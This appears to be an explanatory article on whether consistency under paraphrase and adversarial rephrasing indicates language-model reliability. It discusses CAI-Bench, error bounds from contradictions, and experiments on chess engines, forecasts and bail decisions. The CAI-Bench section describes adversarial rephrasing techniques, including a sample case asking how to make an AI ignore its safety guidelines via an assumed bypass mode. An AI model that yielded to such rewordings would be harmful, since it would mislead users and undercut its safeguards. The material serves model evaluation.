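# Consistency under adversarial rephrasing as a measure of AI model reliability in high-stakes domains

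## What do consistency, adversarial rephrasing and reliability mean?

A large language model's answer depends on the wording of a question as well as its meaning. Consistency under adversarial rephrasing measures how much the wording matters. An evaluator asks the model one question in several wordings, including some chosen because they are likely to change the answer, and scores how far the answers agree in substance. Some evaluators then treat the score as a sign of reliability. They infer that if the model agrees with itself however people ask, a clinic or a law firm can depend on it. Much of the confusion about this inference arises because different authors define "consistency" and "reliability" differently.

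The readme of *contradish*, a software package that tests language models for contradictions, includes the example of a shop's support assistant instructed to allow refunds only within 30 days (Joseph, 2026). When a customer asks whether she can get a refund after 45 days, the assistant replies that refunds are available only within 30 days of purchase. Another customer writes that he bought the item six weeks ago and would like to return it, and the assistant tells him that the shop can usually make exceptions for recent purchases.

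The two questions differ slightly in meaning, since six weeks is 42 days and a return is not quite a refund. They count as paraphrases because both have the same correct answer under the 30-day rule. In this kind of test, a paraphrase is a rewording that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and a flip is a change of answer between two such wordings. The flip in the refund case causes two problems. At least one customer was told something untrue about the policy, and two people with the same claim were treated differently, which would be unfair whatever the policy was.

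### Four kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2019 to 2025 and finds no agreed definition of consistency. Some authors define it to suit their experiment, others give no definition, and some of the definitions contradict each other. It helps to specify what the evaluator changes between answers. We can write the model's answer as $A(w, h, s)$, where $w$ is the wording of the question, $h$ is the conversation so far and $s$ is the random draw the model uses to generate its words.

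To measure consistency across repeated samples, the evaluator changes only $s$, sending the identical prompt several times and comparing the replies. The replies can differ because most deployed models choose each next word partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate the measured inconsistency, since it makes the model more likely to choose words it would normally be unlikely to use.

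A test of consistency across paraphrases changes $w$ and keeps the meaning. The usual formal statement of this consistency is $f(X) = f(Y)$ whenever $X$ and $Y$ mean the same. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, includes a metric that compares answers over 15 paraphrases of a single prompt. It also includes the Consistency Rate, which counts agreement over different prompts and different random seeds, and so combines the effects of wording and chance. Some mixing is hard to avoid. Suppose the support assistant refuses the late refund with probability 0.9 whatever the wording. Two single replies will then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$, and an evaluator who samples each wording once will record an 18% flip rate even though the wording has no effect.

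Adversarial rephrasing also changes $w$, but the evaluator looks for wordings that will make the model fail, such as a message full of distress, a false presupposition, or a claim to be a doctor. The flip rate over ordinary paraphrases estimates how much inconsistency ordinary users will encounter, while the flip rate over adversarial ones is closer to a worst case and depends on how good the evaluator is at finding weak spots. It is also unclear how much an evaluator can add to a message before it becomes a different question.

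Consistency after pushback keeps the original question fixed and changes $h$. The model answers, and the user then disputes the answer. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) includes eight fixed messages for this purpose. The mildest is "Are you sure?". In others, the user insults the model, claims expertise, says that most people disagree, or cheerfully "agrees" with a wrong answer that the model never gave. A flip here is harder to interpret than a flip between paraphrases, because the user's disagreement is new information and users who disagree are sometimes right.

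"Self-consistency" is also the name of a decoding method by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which a model works through a problem several times and the majority answer is selected. *Self-Consistency & Contradiction*, an annotated reading list, distinguishes this method from the property of self-consistency: the vote often improves the final answer, but it does not show that the underlying model is coherent. If seven of ten attempts give one dose and three give another, the vote returns the first dose, but the attempts still disagree.

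### CheckList and ParaRel

Testing a model by rewording its input predates chat assistants. According to the same reading list, CheckList (Ribeiro et al., 2020) established invariance tests for language software. In an invariance test, the evaluator changes the input in a way that should not change the output, such as by paraphrasing it, and counts any change in the output as a failure.

A year later, Elazar and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to factual knowledge with ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased queries. Many later studies adopted that work's definition of consistency, which Novikova and colleagues give as the ability to make consistent decisions in semantically equivalent contexts. Most models at the time were BERT-style systems that filled in missing words, so early studies could compare answers by matching words. Free-form replies made that impossible, and later work measured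 similarity in meaning instead. Elazar and colleagues also tried to train directly for consistency, with a loss function that penalised disagreement.

Much of the appeal of an invariance test is that it needs no answer key. To check whether a model is right about tenancy law, an evaluator needs a lawyer to write down the correct answers and revise them when the law changes. A list of rewordings is enough to check whether the model's answers are consistent. The obvious drawback is that the test compares those answers only with each other, not with the law.

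### Two senses of reliability

In psychometrics, the theory of mental and educational testing, a measurement is reliable if it comes out the same when one repeats it. Classical test theory writes an observed score as $X = T + E$, a "true score" plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in $X$ that comes from $T$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

The name "true score" is misleading. $T$ is the average a person would get over many repetitions of the same test, so any error that recurs every time becomes part of $T$ and does not lower $\rho$. A thermometer that always reads 1.5 degrees low is highly reliable in this sense, but it will miss fevers. Psychometricians use the word "validity" for whether an instrument measures what its users think it does. One standard way to estimate reliability is to give people two differently worded forms of a test and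 see how well the scores match, which is very nearly what a paraphrase test does with a model.

Some AI researchers use "reliability" in this way. In *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) put opinion questions on 20 topics to ten models, asking each question five times. They placed the answers on a scale from −1 to 1 and defined a model's reliability on a question as one minus half the average distance between pairs of its answers. If four of the five answers are "agree" (−0.5) and one is "disagree" (0.5), four of the ten pairs lie a distance of 1 apart, and the score is $1 - \frac{4 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.8$. Under direct questioning the models scored between 0.89 and 0.99. The score cannot measure correctness, because the questions, such as whether political correctness has gone too far, have no agreed right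 answer.

This kind of reliability doesn't guarantee other kinds of consistency. LLaMA 3.3 70B, the model that scored 0.99, came last with 0.36 on a second measure, which captures whether a model takes a similar stance across different questions on one topic. The score is low partly because the model favoured strong opinions, and answers at the ends of a scale have more room to spread. Still, its stance varied from one question to the next, even though it gave almost the same answer whenever a question was repeated.

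Engineers define reliability differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk management framework that the US standards institute NIST publishes as AI 100-1, follows an international standard in defining it as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The chapter describes reliability as a goal for the system's overall correctness in expected use. It defines accuracy separately, as closeness to the true values, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances. NIST is now revising the framework. Under the current definition, a medical assistant that gives the same wrong dose every time is unreliable, because it doesn't perform "as required". The "given conditions" include the system's actual users and what they type, which may look little like a list of wordings chosen to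 cause errors.

NIST's earlier definition of reliability was closer to the psychometric one. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) called a model reliable if its output is "insensitive to small changes in its input" and free from measurement bias. A paraphrase test measures the first condition almost directly.

The claim that consistency is a proxy for reliability depends on how reliability is defined. If reliability means repeatability, the claim is close to true by definition, because a consistency score is then an estimate of reliability. How good that estimate is depends on the number of samples and the quality of the rewordings. If reliability means performing as required, the claim also needs the premise that answers that stay the same are mostly correct.

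Two versions of the refund assistant show how consistency can differ from reliability. Assistant A has the policy wrong and answers all nine wordings of the question by saying that a refund after 45 days is no problem. Assistant B correctly refuses the refund for eight wordings and hints at an exception for the ninth. A is more consistent, but B is more reliable because it performs as required eight times out of nine, while A never does. People who propose consistency as a proxy for reliability would accept this. Experiments are needed to find out how often real models behave like A.

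Most authors claim only that inconsistency is a reason to distrust a model, not that consistency is enough to trust it. Anthropic (2026), on its Alignment Science Blog, calls a lack of consistency on a set of questions a good indicator that one cannot, by default, trust a model's reasoning there. Novikova and colleagues call consistency a "prerequisite" for deployment in high-stakes domains, and add that a model may be internally consistent and factually wrong. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have come to see response consistency as essential for high-stakes use, and argues that evaluators should study how it depends on accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists consistency as one of four dimensions of reliability. A prerequisite is a necessary condition, but clearing a model for use because of its consistency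 score treats consistency as something like a sufficient condition, which is a much stronger claim.

### What makes a domain high-stakes

The standard examples of high-stakes domains are medicine, law and finance, where people act on what the model tells them. Errors in these fields can do serious harm, and the person who receives the answer usually cannot check it. A programmer can discover that code is faulty by running it, but a patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together cannot test the answer without taking them.

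Such a user asks once, in her own words, and sees one answer, so she never sees any contradictory answers that other wordings would produce. That is a fair argument for having evaluators rephrase the question on her behalf. But Assistant A's repeated wrong answer is also especially dangerous here, because nobody in the conversation is in a position to notice the error, and an evaluator who only compares answers across wordings will miss it too.

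### CAI-Bench

The clearest current statement of the stronger claim is CAI-Bench, a benchmark that Joseph distributes with *contradish*. Its main set, version 2, covers 20 domains with 12 cases each. Every case has one plain question and eight adversarial rephrasings, which makes $240 \times 9 = 2{,}160$ rows, of which 1,920 are rephrasings. The domains include healthcare, medication, mental health, law, finance and immigration, as well as food delivery, travel and telecommunications. The package describes all 20 as high-stakes, although food delivery hardly meets the test in the previous section.

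Eight techniques generate the rephrasings: emotional, presuppose, casual, sympathy, authority, hypothetical, boundary and indirect. In one sample case, the user asks how to make an AI ignore its safety guidelines. In the emotional version, the user starts out upset because the AI keeps refusing. In the presuppose version, the user assumes that AIs have a built-in bypass mode. Separate suites, each with its own score, cover four-turn conversations under mounting pressure, six languages, and pairs of techniques used together. The main score therefore covers adversarial rephrasing within a single message and excludes pushback.

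A second language model acts as judge and gives each reply a consistency score. By default it comes from a different company than the model under test, so that no company's model marks its own stablemate. With $c_i$ for the consistency score of rephrasing $i$, the headline metric is

$$\text{CAI Strain} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i$$

so that 0 is perfect consistency and lower is better. Say that six of a case's eight rephrasings score 1.0, one scores 0.5 and one, an almost complete contradiction, scores 0.1. The mean is $6.6 / 8 = 0.825$ and the Strain is 0.175.

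Joseph rates a model below 0.20 as "stable. Safe to ship." From 0.20 to 0.40 it is marginal, and above 0.40 it is unstable. The case in the last paragraph falls in the stable range despite its contradiction. A model can also be rated stable on the whole benchmark despite many such failures, because the overall figure is an unweighted mean over cases. If 47 of the 240 cases scored the maximum Strain of 1.0 and the rest were perfect, the overall figure would be $47 / 240 \approx 0.196$.

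A severity-weighted version of the score partly addresses this. Critical cases count four times, high-severity ones 2.5 times, medium ones 1.5 times and low ones once. If this is an ordinary weighted average, a critical case with a Strain of 0.40 and a low-severity case with a Strain of 0 average 0.20 without weights and $\frac{4 \times 0.40}{5} = 0.32$ with them. The documentation recommends the weighted score over the raw one for safety evaluation, but the "Safe to ship" label applies to the raw score.

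The thresholds look provisional. The *contradish* readme contains a second scale for the same metric, which rates scores up to 0.25 as "good" and scores from there to 0.50 as "ok". The refund contradiction at the start of this section's example has a Strain of 0.46, so it is unstable on one scale and ok on the other. The 0.20 threshold seems to be carried over from earlier versions, in which higher scores were better. Version 0.2.2, described as a tool for testing "reasoning stability", let users set their own pass mark for consistency, and the sample code in its readme set it at 0.80. In version 0.4.1, a score of 0.80 or more was "Safe to ship", and the accompanying benchmark was a different one, with 300 pairs of questions. When the score changed direction, the pass mark became $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$ and the refund example's 0.54 became 0.46, so the pass mark stayed equivalent even though the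 test set had changed. None of these readmes gives data linking the pass mark to an error rate in use.

The position of the threshold matters because all three models with scores in the 2026 readme score below it (Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.118, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 0.141 and GPT-4o at 0.179). By this scale, each would be safe to ship for uses that include advice on medication. But the formula for Strain has no term for correctness, and the format of a benchmark case has fields for the question, its rephrasings and its severity, but none for the correct answer. Assistant A from the refund example would score a perfect 0.00, and so would a model that declined every question in the same words. Users who write their own test cases can bring in a little correctness by adding notes for the judge, such as "should say no".

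The theory behind the benchmark makes a broader claim than the benchmark does. *The Compression-Aware Intelligence Laws (Mirror Codex Framework)* (Joseph, 2025), a short work from the year before, proposed that contradictions give a "universal signal" for detecting hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, in both AI systems and human thinking. A companion piece, *Six Systemic Laws for Safe Contradiction-Aware Reasoning* (2025), ties hallucination to conflict inside the model when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. The package never spells out the initials CAI, but they very likely stand for Compression-Aware Intelligence, because the package shares an author and the word "strain" with these works. A universal signal would also have to detect Assistant A, which is not possible by comparing wordings.

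One author wrote CAI-Bench and cites it as a technical report in the project's own code repository, and it seems to have had no outside review or replication. Parts of it are unfinished. Joseph plans to have domain experts check whether each rephrasing means the same as the original, and to base the headline figure only on cases where their agreement is at least 0.80. For now, every case in version 2 has a placeholder agreement of 1.0, so the filter removes nothing. The package can nevertheless export its results as a timestamped compliance document, aligned with the NIST framework and the EU AI Act, for a company to give its lawyers. A forum post titled *contradish is a python library now being used by legal teams* claims that lawyers already audit AI systems with it, but names no team and gives no evidence.

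## What does a contradiction prove about a model?

In the refund example, anyone can tell without reading the shop's policy that at least one customer heard something false, because two contradictory replies cannot both be true. The same reasoning works for a drug interaction or a filing deadline. It is the best argument for testing models by rewording, because an evaluator who cannot judge any single answer can still prove that some of the answers are wrong.

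Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, makes the same point about two experts who take the same test. If they disagree on any question, they cannot both have a perfect score, but if they agree on every question, any score is still possible. This also applies to a model that answers two wordings of each question. Corrada-Emmanuel compares alarms built on this logic to smoke alarms, which detect that something is wrong but can't find the cause or fix it.

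### A rule that needs no answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the argument a general form. They wanted a way to test systems that outperform people, where no human can write the answer key. The evaluator picks a relation $P$ between inputs and a relation $Q$ between outputs, such that whenever $P$ holds of the inputs, $Q$ must hold of the correct answers. A model $f$ is then consistent with respect to $P$ and $Q$ if, for all inputs,

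$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

For paraphrases, $P$ is "these questions mean the same" and $Q$ is "these answers agree". The rule also covers questions that mean different things. If a model assigns Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must assign at least a 50% chance to Argentina surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win without doing so. If it assigns only 40% to the group stage, we can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is bad.

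The rule assumes that correct answers exist, even if nobody knows them, and that the evaluator is right that $P$ guarantees $Q$. If both assumptions hold, a single counterexample proves that the model makes mistakes. Proving that a model is consistent is much harder, since the rule covers every possible input. Software engineers have used this approach, called metamorphic testing, since at least 1998. They check a relation between several runs of a program because they cannot check the output of any one run. The invariance tests in CheckList are the simplest case of this method.

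### How much error a contradiction rate implies

A contradiction rate also puts a lower bound on the error rate. Take a pair of wordings, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so $e_1 + e_2 \ge 1$. Averaging over many separate pairs, of which a share $d$ contradict, gives

$$\text{mean error} \ge \frac{d}{2}$$

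If the two answers contradict each other in 30% of pairs, at least 15% of all answers are wrong. The error rate is exactly 15% when each contradictory pair contains one right answer and the model makes no errors on the pairs that agree.

With more than two wordings the bound gets tighter. Suppose the evaluator asks a question in $k$ wordings and the model's commonest answer appears $m$ times. Only one answer can be correct, so at most $m$ of the $k$ replies are right and the error on that question is at least $1 - m/k$. Over $N$ questions,

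$$\text{mean error} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{m_j}{k}$$

Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model gives the same answer to all five wordings on 80 questions and splits three to two on the other 20. In the best case, the model's most common answer to each question is correct, and accuracy is $(80 \times 5 + 20 \times 3)/500 = 92\%$. In the worst case, the model never gives the correct answer, and accuracy is 0. If every question is yes or no, one side of each split must be correct, so the model gives at least $20 \times 2 = 40$ correct replies out of 500, or 8%.

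So accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 92%, or from 8 to 92% for yes-or-no questions. The range is wide because the 80 unanimous sets could be entirely right or entirely wrong. Strict accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right in every wording, is at most 80%, since no split set can qualify.

The way an evaluator counts contradictions also affects the minimum error rate they can infer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each phrased five ways, and its answers split three to two on 20 of them. Each split produces six contradictory pairs out of ten, so 120 of the 1,000 pairs contradict, or 12%. At least one answer in each contradictory pair is wrong, so halving that rate gives a minimum error rate of 6%. Counting by question gives a higher minimum of 8%, because at least two of the five answers in each split are wrong, or 40 of all 500 answers.

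When an evaluator compares each rewording with one plain question, half the contradiction rate $d$ is not a reliable lower bound on the error rate, because every pair contains the same answer. Suppose the model gets the plain question wrong and all eight rewordings right. All eight pairs contradict, so $d$ is 100%, but only one of the nine answers is wrong. The bound of $d/2$ would hold only for an average that counts the plain answer eight times.

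The error in numerical answers has a similar bound. If a model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for the same event, and the correct value is $y$, then $|0.9 - y| + |0.5 - y| \ge 0.4$ for any $y$, so the two answers are off by at least 0.2 on average.

### Chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tried the rule on chess first, because chess engines already play far better than people. They mainly tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) to 1 (a win). They took 400,000 positions from a database of master-level games and generated another 200,000 random positions without pawns. Pawns are the only pieces that move in one direction, so rotating or mirroring a board without them doesn't change the correct score, provided castling is also impossible.

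The other checks use ordinary positions. Swapping White's and Black's set-ups should not change the score for the player to move. Playing the only legal move, or the move the engine rates best, should not change the expected result.

| Check on Leela | Positions | Scores differ by over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a pawnless board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
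| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | <0.01% |

The top row is not quite comparable with the rest because it records the largest difference across seven transformations of each board. Large contradictions were rare in every row, but some were glaring. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After Fluri and colleagues played the move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate.

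They then searched for failures deliberately. A genetic algorithm started from random pawnless boards, kept those whose score changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees, and recombined and altered them over 20 generations. It found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling, but only among large contradictions. Score differences exceeded 0.75 in 0.09% of the algorithm's boards, against 0.01% for random sampling, while differences above 0.05 were less common (8.9% against 15.0%). Each method examined 50,000 boards, so 0.01% is about five boards and the ninefold ratio is rough. Two repeat runs of the algorithm gave 0.2% and 0.08% instead of 0.09%.

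The engine was the same under both methods, so the extra failures came from a better search. This matters when someone compares two models on wordings designed to make one of them fail.

Stronger engines did contradict themselves less. Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations cut its failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. But two about equally strong versions of Stockfish, another engine, differed threefold in how often they contradicted themselves. One evaluates positions with a neural network and the other with hand-written rules, and Fluri and colleagues adjusted both to play about as well as Leela. When the two sides changed places, the neural version's score moved by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of positions, compared with 1.4% for the hand-written version. The hand-written version needed far more search to reach that strength, and it lost most of its advantage in consistency when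 it searched no more than the neural version.

### Forecasts

Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 380 forecasting questions in 1,220 variants. They scored each violation of consistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. Under the negation rule, for instance, the probability that women will make up over half of the US Senate in 2035 and the probability that they will not must sum to one. GPT-4 strongly violated this rule in 10.9% of cases and GPT-3.5-turbo in 52.6%. Across paraphrases of the same question, the rates were 12.5% for GPT-4 and 30.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The models also forecast quantities that can only move one way, such as the men's 100-metre record in successive years. GPT-4 got the order badly wrong for 16% of these quantities and GPT-3.5-turbo for 42%.

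The highest violation rates were for Bayes' rule, which requires that $\Pr(A \mid B)\Pr(B) = \Pr(B \mid A)\Pr(A)$. GPT-4 strongly violated it 58.8% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo 68.6%. These figures look worse than they are, because the violation score for this check is the square root of the gap between the two sides. A gap of only 0.04 gives a score of 0.2, so products of 0.30 and 0.35 already count as a strong violation.

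Some of the disagreement could have been chance. To check, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times with identical wording. About 6% of questions showed a strong violation, compared with roughly 30% when the wording changed, so randomness explained less than a fifth of the contradictions.

Two of them continued the work in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024). Forecasters are never perfectly consistent, and a model that gives a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next is not useless. Their measure therefore grows smoothly with the size of the contradiction. It treats the forecasts as betting odds and computes the profit that a clever opponent could guarantee, whatever happens. If $p$ is the forecast for an event and $q$ the forecast for its negation, the guaranteed profit is

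$$V = -2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation score about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but they score about 0.057, because near 0 or 1 a small change in probability is a large change in the odds. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks. The threshold is stricter than the one in the 2023 experiment, so these rates do not mean that o1-mini was worse than GPT-4.

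### Court cases and bail

The legal experiments are closest to the uses that worry people. Fluri and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the facts of a case amounted to a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. It was right on about 82% of test cases. When they paraphrased one fact at random, the prediction flipped only if the predicted probability had already been close to 50%. When they instead paraphrased the fact the classifier weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

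They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected. For each suspect, they wrote ten variants that changed only the criminal record, making it clearly better or clearly worse. In 78 cases (5%), the decision changed in the wrong direction. For example, the model might refuse a suspect bail but grant it after they added a crime to his record.

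Most of the 78 violations were milder than that example. Only ten were full reversals between yes and no. In the other 68, at least one reply was undecided or left the matter to the judge. At a higher temperature, two of the 21 violations were full reversals.

### Contradictions between linked questions

Recent benchmarks apply the rule to questions that differ in meaning but constrain each other's answers. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* (2026) introduced ConsistencyBench, which has 1,904 questions in 493 logically connected sets. One kind of failure is to accept a conditional but deny its contrapositive, such as accepting that every licensed drug has passed a trial but denying that a drug that has passed no trial is unlicensed. GPT-4.1 did best of the eighteen models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. It answered 83.0% of individual questions correctly but was consistent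 on only 46.7% of sets. The two figures differed by 36 to 57 percentage points for every model.

That gap is less serious than it sounds, because most of it comes from requiring several right answers at once. A set contains 3.9 questions on average. If a set passes only when every answer in it is right, a model that is right 83% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, will pass about $0.83^{3.9} \approx 48\%$ of sets. GPT-4.1's 46.7% is roughly what its ordinary error rate would produce. If a set can also pass with wrong answers that are consistent with each other, random errors would allow a somewhat higher score, so they would explain a little less of the gap, but still most of it.

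*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) presents a benchmark of 350 question families. Each family has a base question, such as whether cats are mammals, and four logical rewrites of it, such as whether it is *not* the case that it is *not* true that cats are mammals. Gu and Chen found that GPT-5.4-mini, without extended reasoning, got 98.9% of the base questions right but answered all five questions correctly in only 60.3% of families, a gap that random errors cannot explain. They call the second figure consistency, but it measures strict accuracy because it requires every answer to be correct.

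A fully correct family includes a correct base question, so in $98.9 - 60.3 = 38.6\%$ of families the model answered the base question correctly but got at least one rewrite wrong. Most of these real contradictions came from contrapositives and double negatives, while changing to the passive voice had almost no effect.

Yet a family that contains a contradiction may contain only one wrong answer in five, so the guaranteed error rate is just $38.6\% \times \frac{1}{5} \approx 7.7\%$. The actual error rate was slightly higher. Gu and Chen's results for each type of rewrite, scored against the answer key, imply that about 9% of all the model's answers were wrong, so a model can contradict itself on well over a third of topics and still be right about 91% of the time.

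The minimum error rate that a contradiction guarantees falls as more answers are needed to produce it. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answers to a bundle of questions about one case file could all be true together. A model's answers to a lawyer might place the letter before the contract, the contract before the payment, and the payment before the letter. Any two of these answers are compatible, but all three can't be true, so at least one is false and the guaranteed error rate is only a third. For $n$ answers that can't all be true, where any smaller group of them is compatible, it is $1/n$.

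Benchmarks of this kind also become too easy over time. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that the best models already scored above 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency, so it generates harder ones automatically. A contradiction rate therefore applies only to the set of questions used to measure it.

### What a contradiction leaves open

A contradiction shows that at least one of a model's answers is wrong, but not which one. Suppose a clinic asks a model in five different wordings whether two drugs are safe together, and three answers are that they are safe and two are that they are not. The majority answer may be the dangerous one. The clinic can reasonably treat the split as a reason to look up the interaction, but nobody should use it to decide whether the drugs are safe together.

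The cause is just as uncertain. Many of GPT-3.5-turbo's worst negation failures occurred because it misread the word "not", or worked out a probability correctly and then reported it for the opposite event. Poor forecasting had little to do with these failures. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort failed 40 of the 50 families about "all" and "some", and all 40 contained at least one wrong answer of "cannot be determined". An evaluator who saw only the failure rate might conclude that the model had reversed the logic, when it had mostly been too cautious.

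A more serious objection is that some questions have no single correct answer, and then the step $e_1 + e_2 \ge 1$ fails. It also fails if the two wordings differ in meaning. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that people often dispute which legal decision is correct, as the existence of appeal courts shows. Suppose the law allows a judge to impose either four or five years for an offence. A model that recommends four years under one wording and five under another has made no legal error, so the error bounds no longer apply. It has still treated like cases differently, which may be a good reason not to use it in court.

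According to Corrada-Emmanuel, disagreement proves only that no possible answer key would give every test-taker the required score, possibly because the test has no correct key. He illustrates this with a dataset in which human experts compare chatbot replies. The experts agree only about 80% of the time, and their disagreement alone doesn't show whether some of them are wrong or the question has no right answer.

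The bail experiment largely avoids the problem. Nobody needs to know which suspects deserve bail to see that a longer criminal record should not improve a suspect's chances of getting it. Judges who disagree about nearly every case could still accept that rule, so a model that breaks it would be wrong by all their standards. Rules like this look more useful in law than plain paraphrase tests, because they only require agreement on how two cases compare.

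### Whether a contradiction should bar a model from use

Many researchers conclude from contradictions that the model itself is hard to trust, not only that some of its answers are wrong. Fluri and colleagues call such flaws "a major barrier to placing trust in current models" for critical decisions. Gu and Chen write that a model that contradicts itself across equivalent wordings cannot be trusted in fields such as law and medicine, even if most of its answers are right. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, say that it is hard to consider a language model reliable without self-consistency. They nevertheless measure consistency as a rate, because they expect no model to be consistent on every prompt.

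Leela is a problem for the strong version of this view because it contradicts itself, sometimes absurdly, yet plays chess better than any human. Barring self-contradicting systems would mean replacing Leela with a weaker player. A single contradiction does prove that a model is fallible, and at one point Fluri and colleagues claim only that an inconsistent model cannot be trusted for "absolute correctness". But every alternative, including doctors and judges, is fallible too.

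Fluri and colleagues would reply that rare errors matter less in chess than in court. An engine's strength is an average over many games, so a blunder in one rare position barely affects it, whereas a defendant gets only one decision. They consider it unacceptable for even one defendant to be better off for having committed more crimes. This objection is about fairness, and it holds however accurate the model is on average. On the narrower question of whether the model is usually right, the chess result is strong evidence that rare contradictions are compatible with excellent performance.

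How often a model contradicts itself therefore matters much more than whether it ever does. If a model contradicts itself on 40% of pairs of questions about drug interactions, at least 20% of its answers are wrong, and a clinic can reject it without an answer key. If it contradicts itself on 0.1% of pairs, the guaranteed error rate is only 0.05%, but the true rate could be that or almost any higher figure, so an evaluator learns little about the model's accuracy from a low contradiction rate.

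Even a high contradiction rate applies only to the wordings in the test. Suppose a model's answers contradict each other for 30% of pairs of adversarial wordings, so at least 15% of its answers to such prompts are wrong. If one user in fifty writes like that, the contradictions prove an error rate of at least $0.15 \times 0.02 = 0.3\%$ across all users. To prove more than that, an evaluator has to know how people word their questions and how often ordinary rewording changes the answer.

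## How often do answers change when only the wording changes?

Rewording a question usually moves a model's average accuracy by only a few points, but it changes a sizeable minority of individual answers. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Same Question, Different Answers*, testing 13 models ranging from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 to GPT-4.1. They used four public benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), TruthfulQA (questions about things many people get wrong), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

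GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, about eight per question on GSM8K. Some were plain rewrites and others used a particular tone, such as casual or formal, but none was designed to trick the model. Automatic checks then removed any that seemed to change the meaning. The models answered in free text under deterministic decoding, always choosing the word to which they assigned the highest probability, so chance should have played little part. For the two factual benchmarks, a panel of other models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

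Average accuracy over the paraphrases was typically within five points of accuracy on the original wording, and the largest change was 7.3 points. For each question, Faghih and colleagues also compared the label a model received on the original wording with its most common label across the paraphrases. The two labels differed for up to 23% of questions. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, the model received at least two different labels.

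Both of the highest figures came from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4.1 did much better, especially in mathematics. Its label changed on 3% of GSM8K questions and 14% of SimpleQA questions, and the share of sets with conflicting labels ranged from 8% on MATH-500 to 30% on SimpleQA.

The 47% figure sounds worse than what any two users would experience, because one odd answer is enough to put a whole set in the conflicting group. If a model gets seven of eight wordings right, the set counts as conflicting, but most pairs of users would still get matching answers. Faghih and colleagues also report the chance that two wordings drawn at random get different labels. With $p_l$ for the share of wordings that get label $l$, it is

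$$1 - \sum_l p_l^2$$

For the set with one wrong answer in eight, the chance that two wordings drawn at random with replacement get different labels is $1 - (0.875^2 + 0.125^2) \approx 0.22$. For Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, 47% of TruthfulQA sets had conflicting labels, but two random wordings of the same question got different labels only 23% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 21% and 10%.

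### How gains and losses cancel

An average can stay still while the answers beneath it move, because rewording also turns wrong answers into right ones. If a share $l$ of questions goes from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = g - l, \qquad \text{questions affected} = g + l$$

Accuracy can stay the same even when rewording changes a model's answers. On TruthfulQA, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 16.9% on the original questions and 16.9% when Faghih and colleagues took its most common label across the paraphrases. Based on their percentages, it got 65 of 385 questions right at first, then lost 22 of those and gained 22 others.

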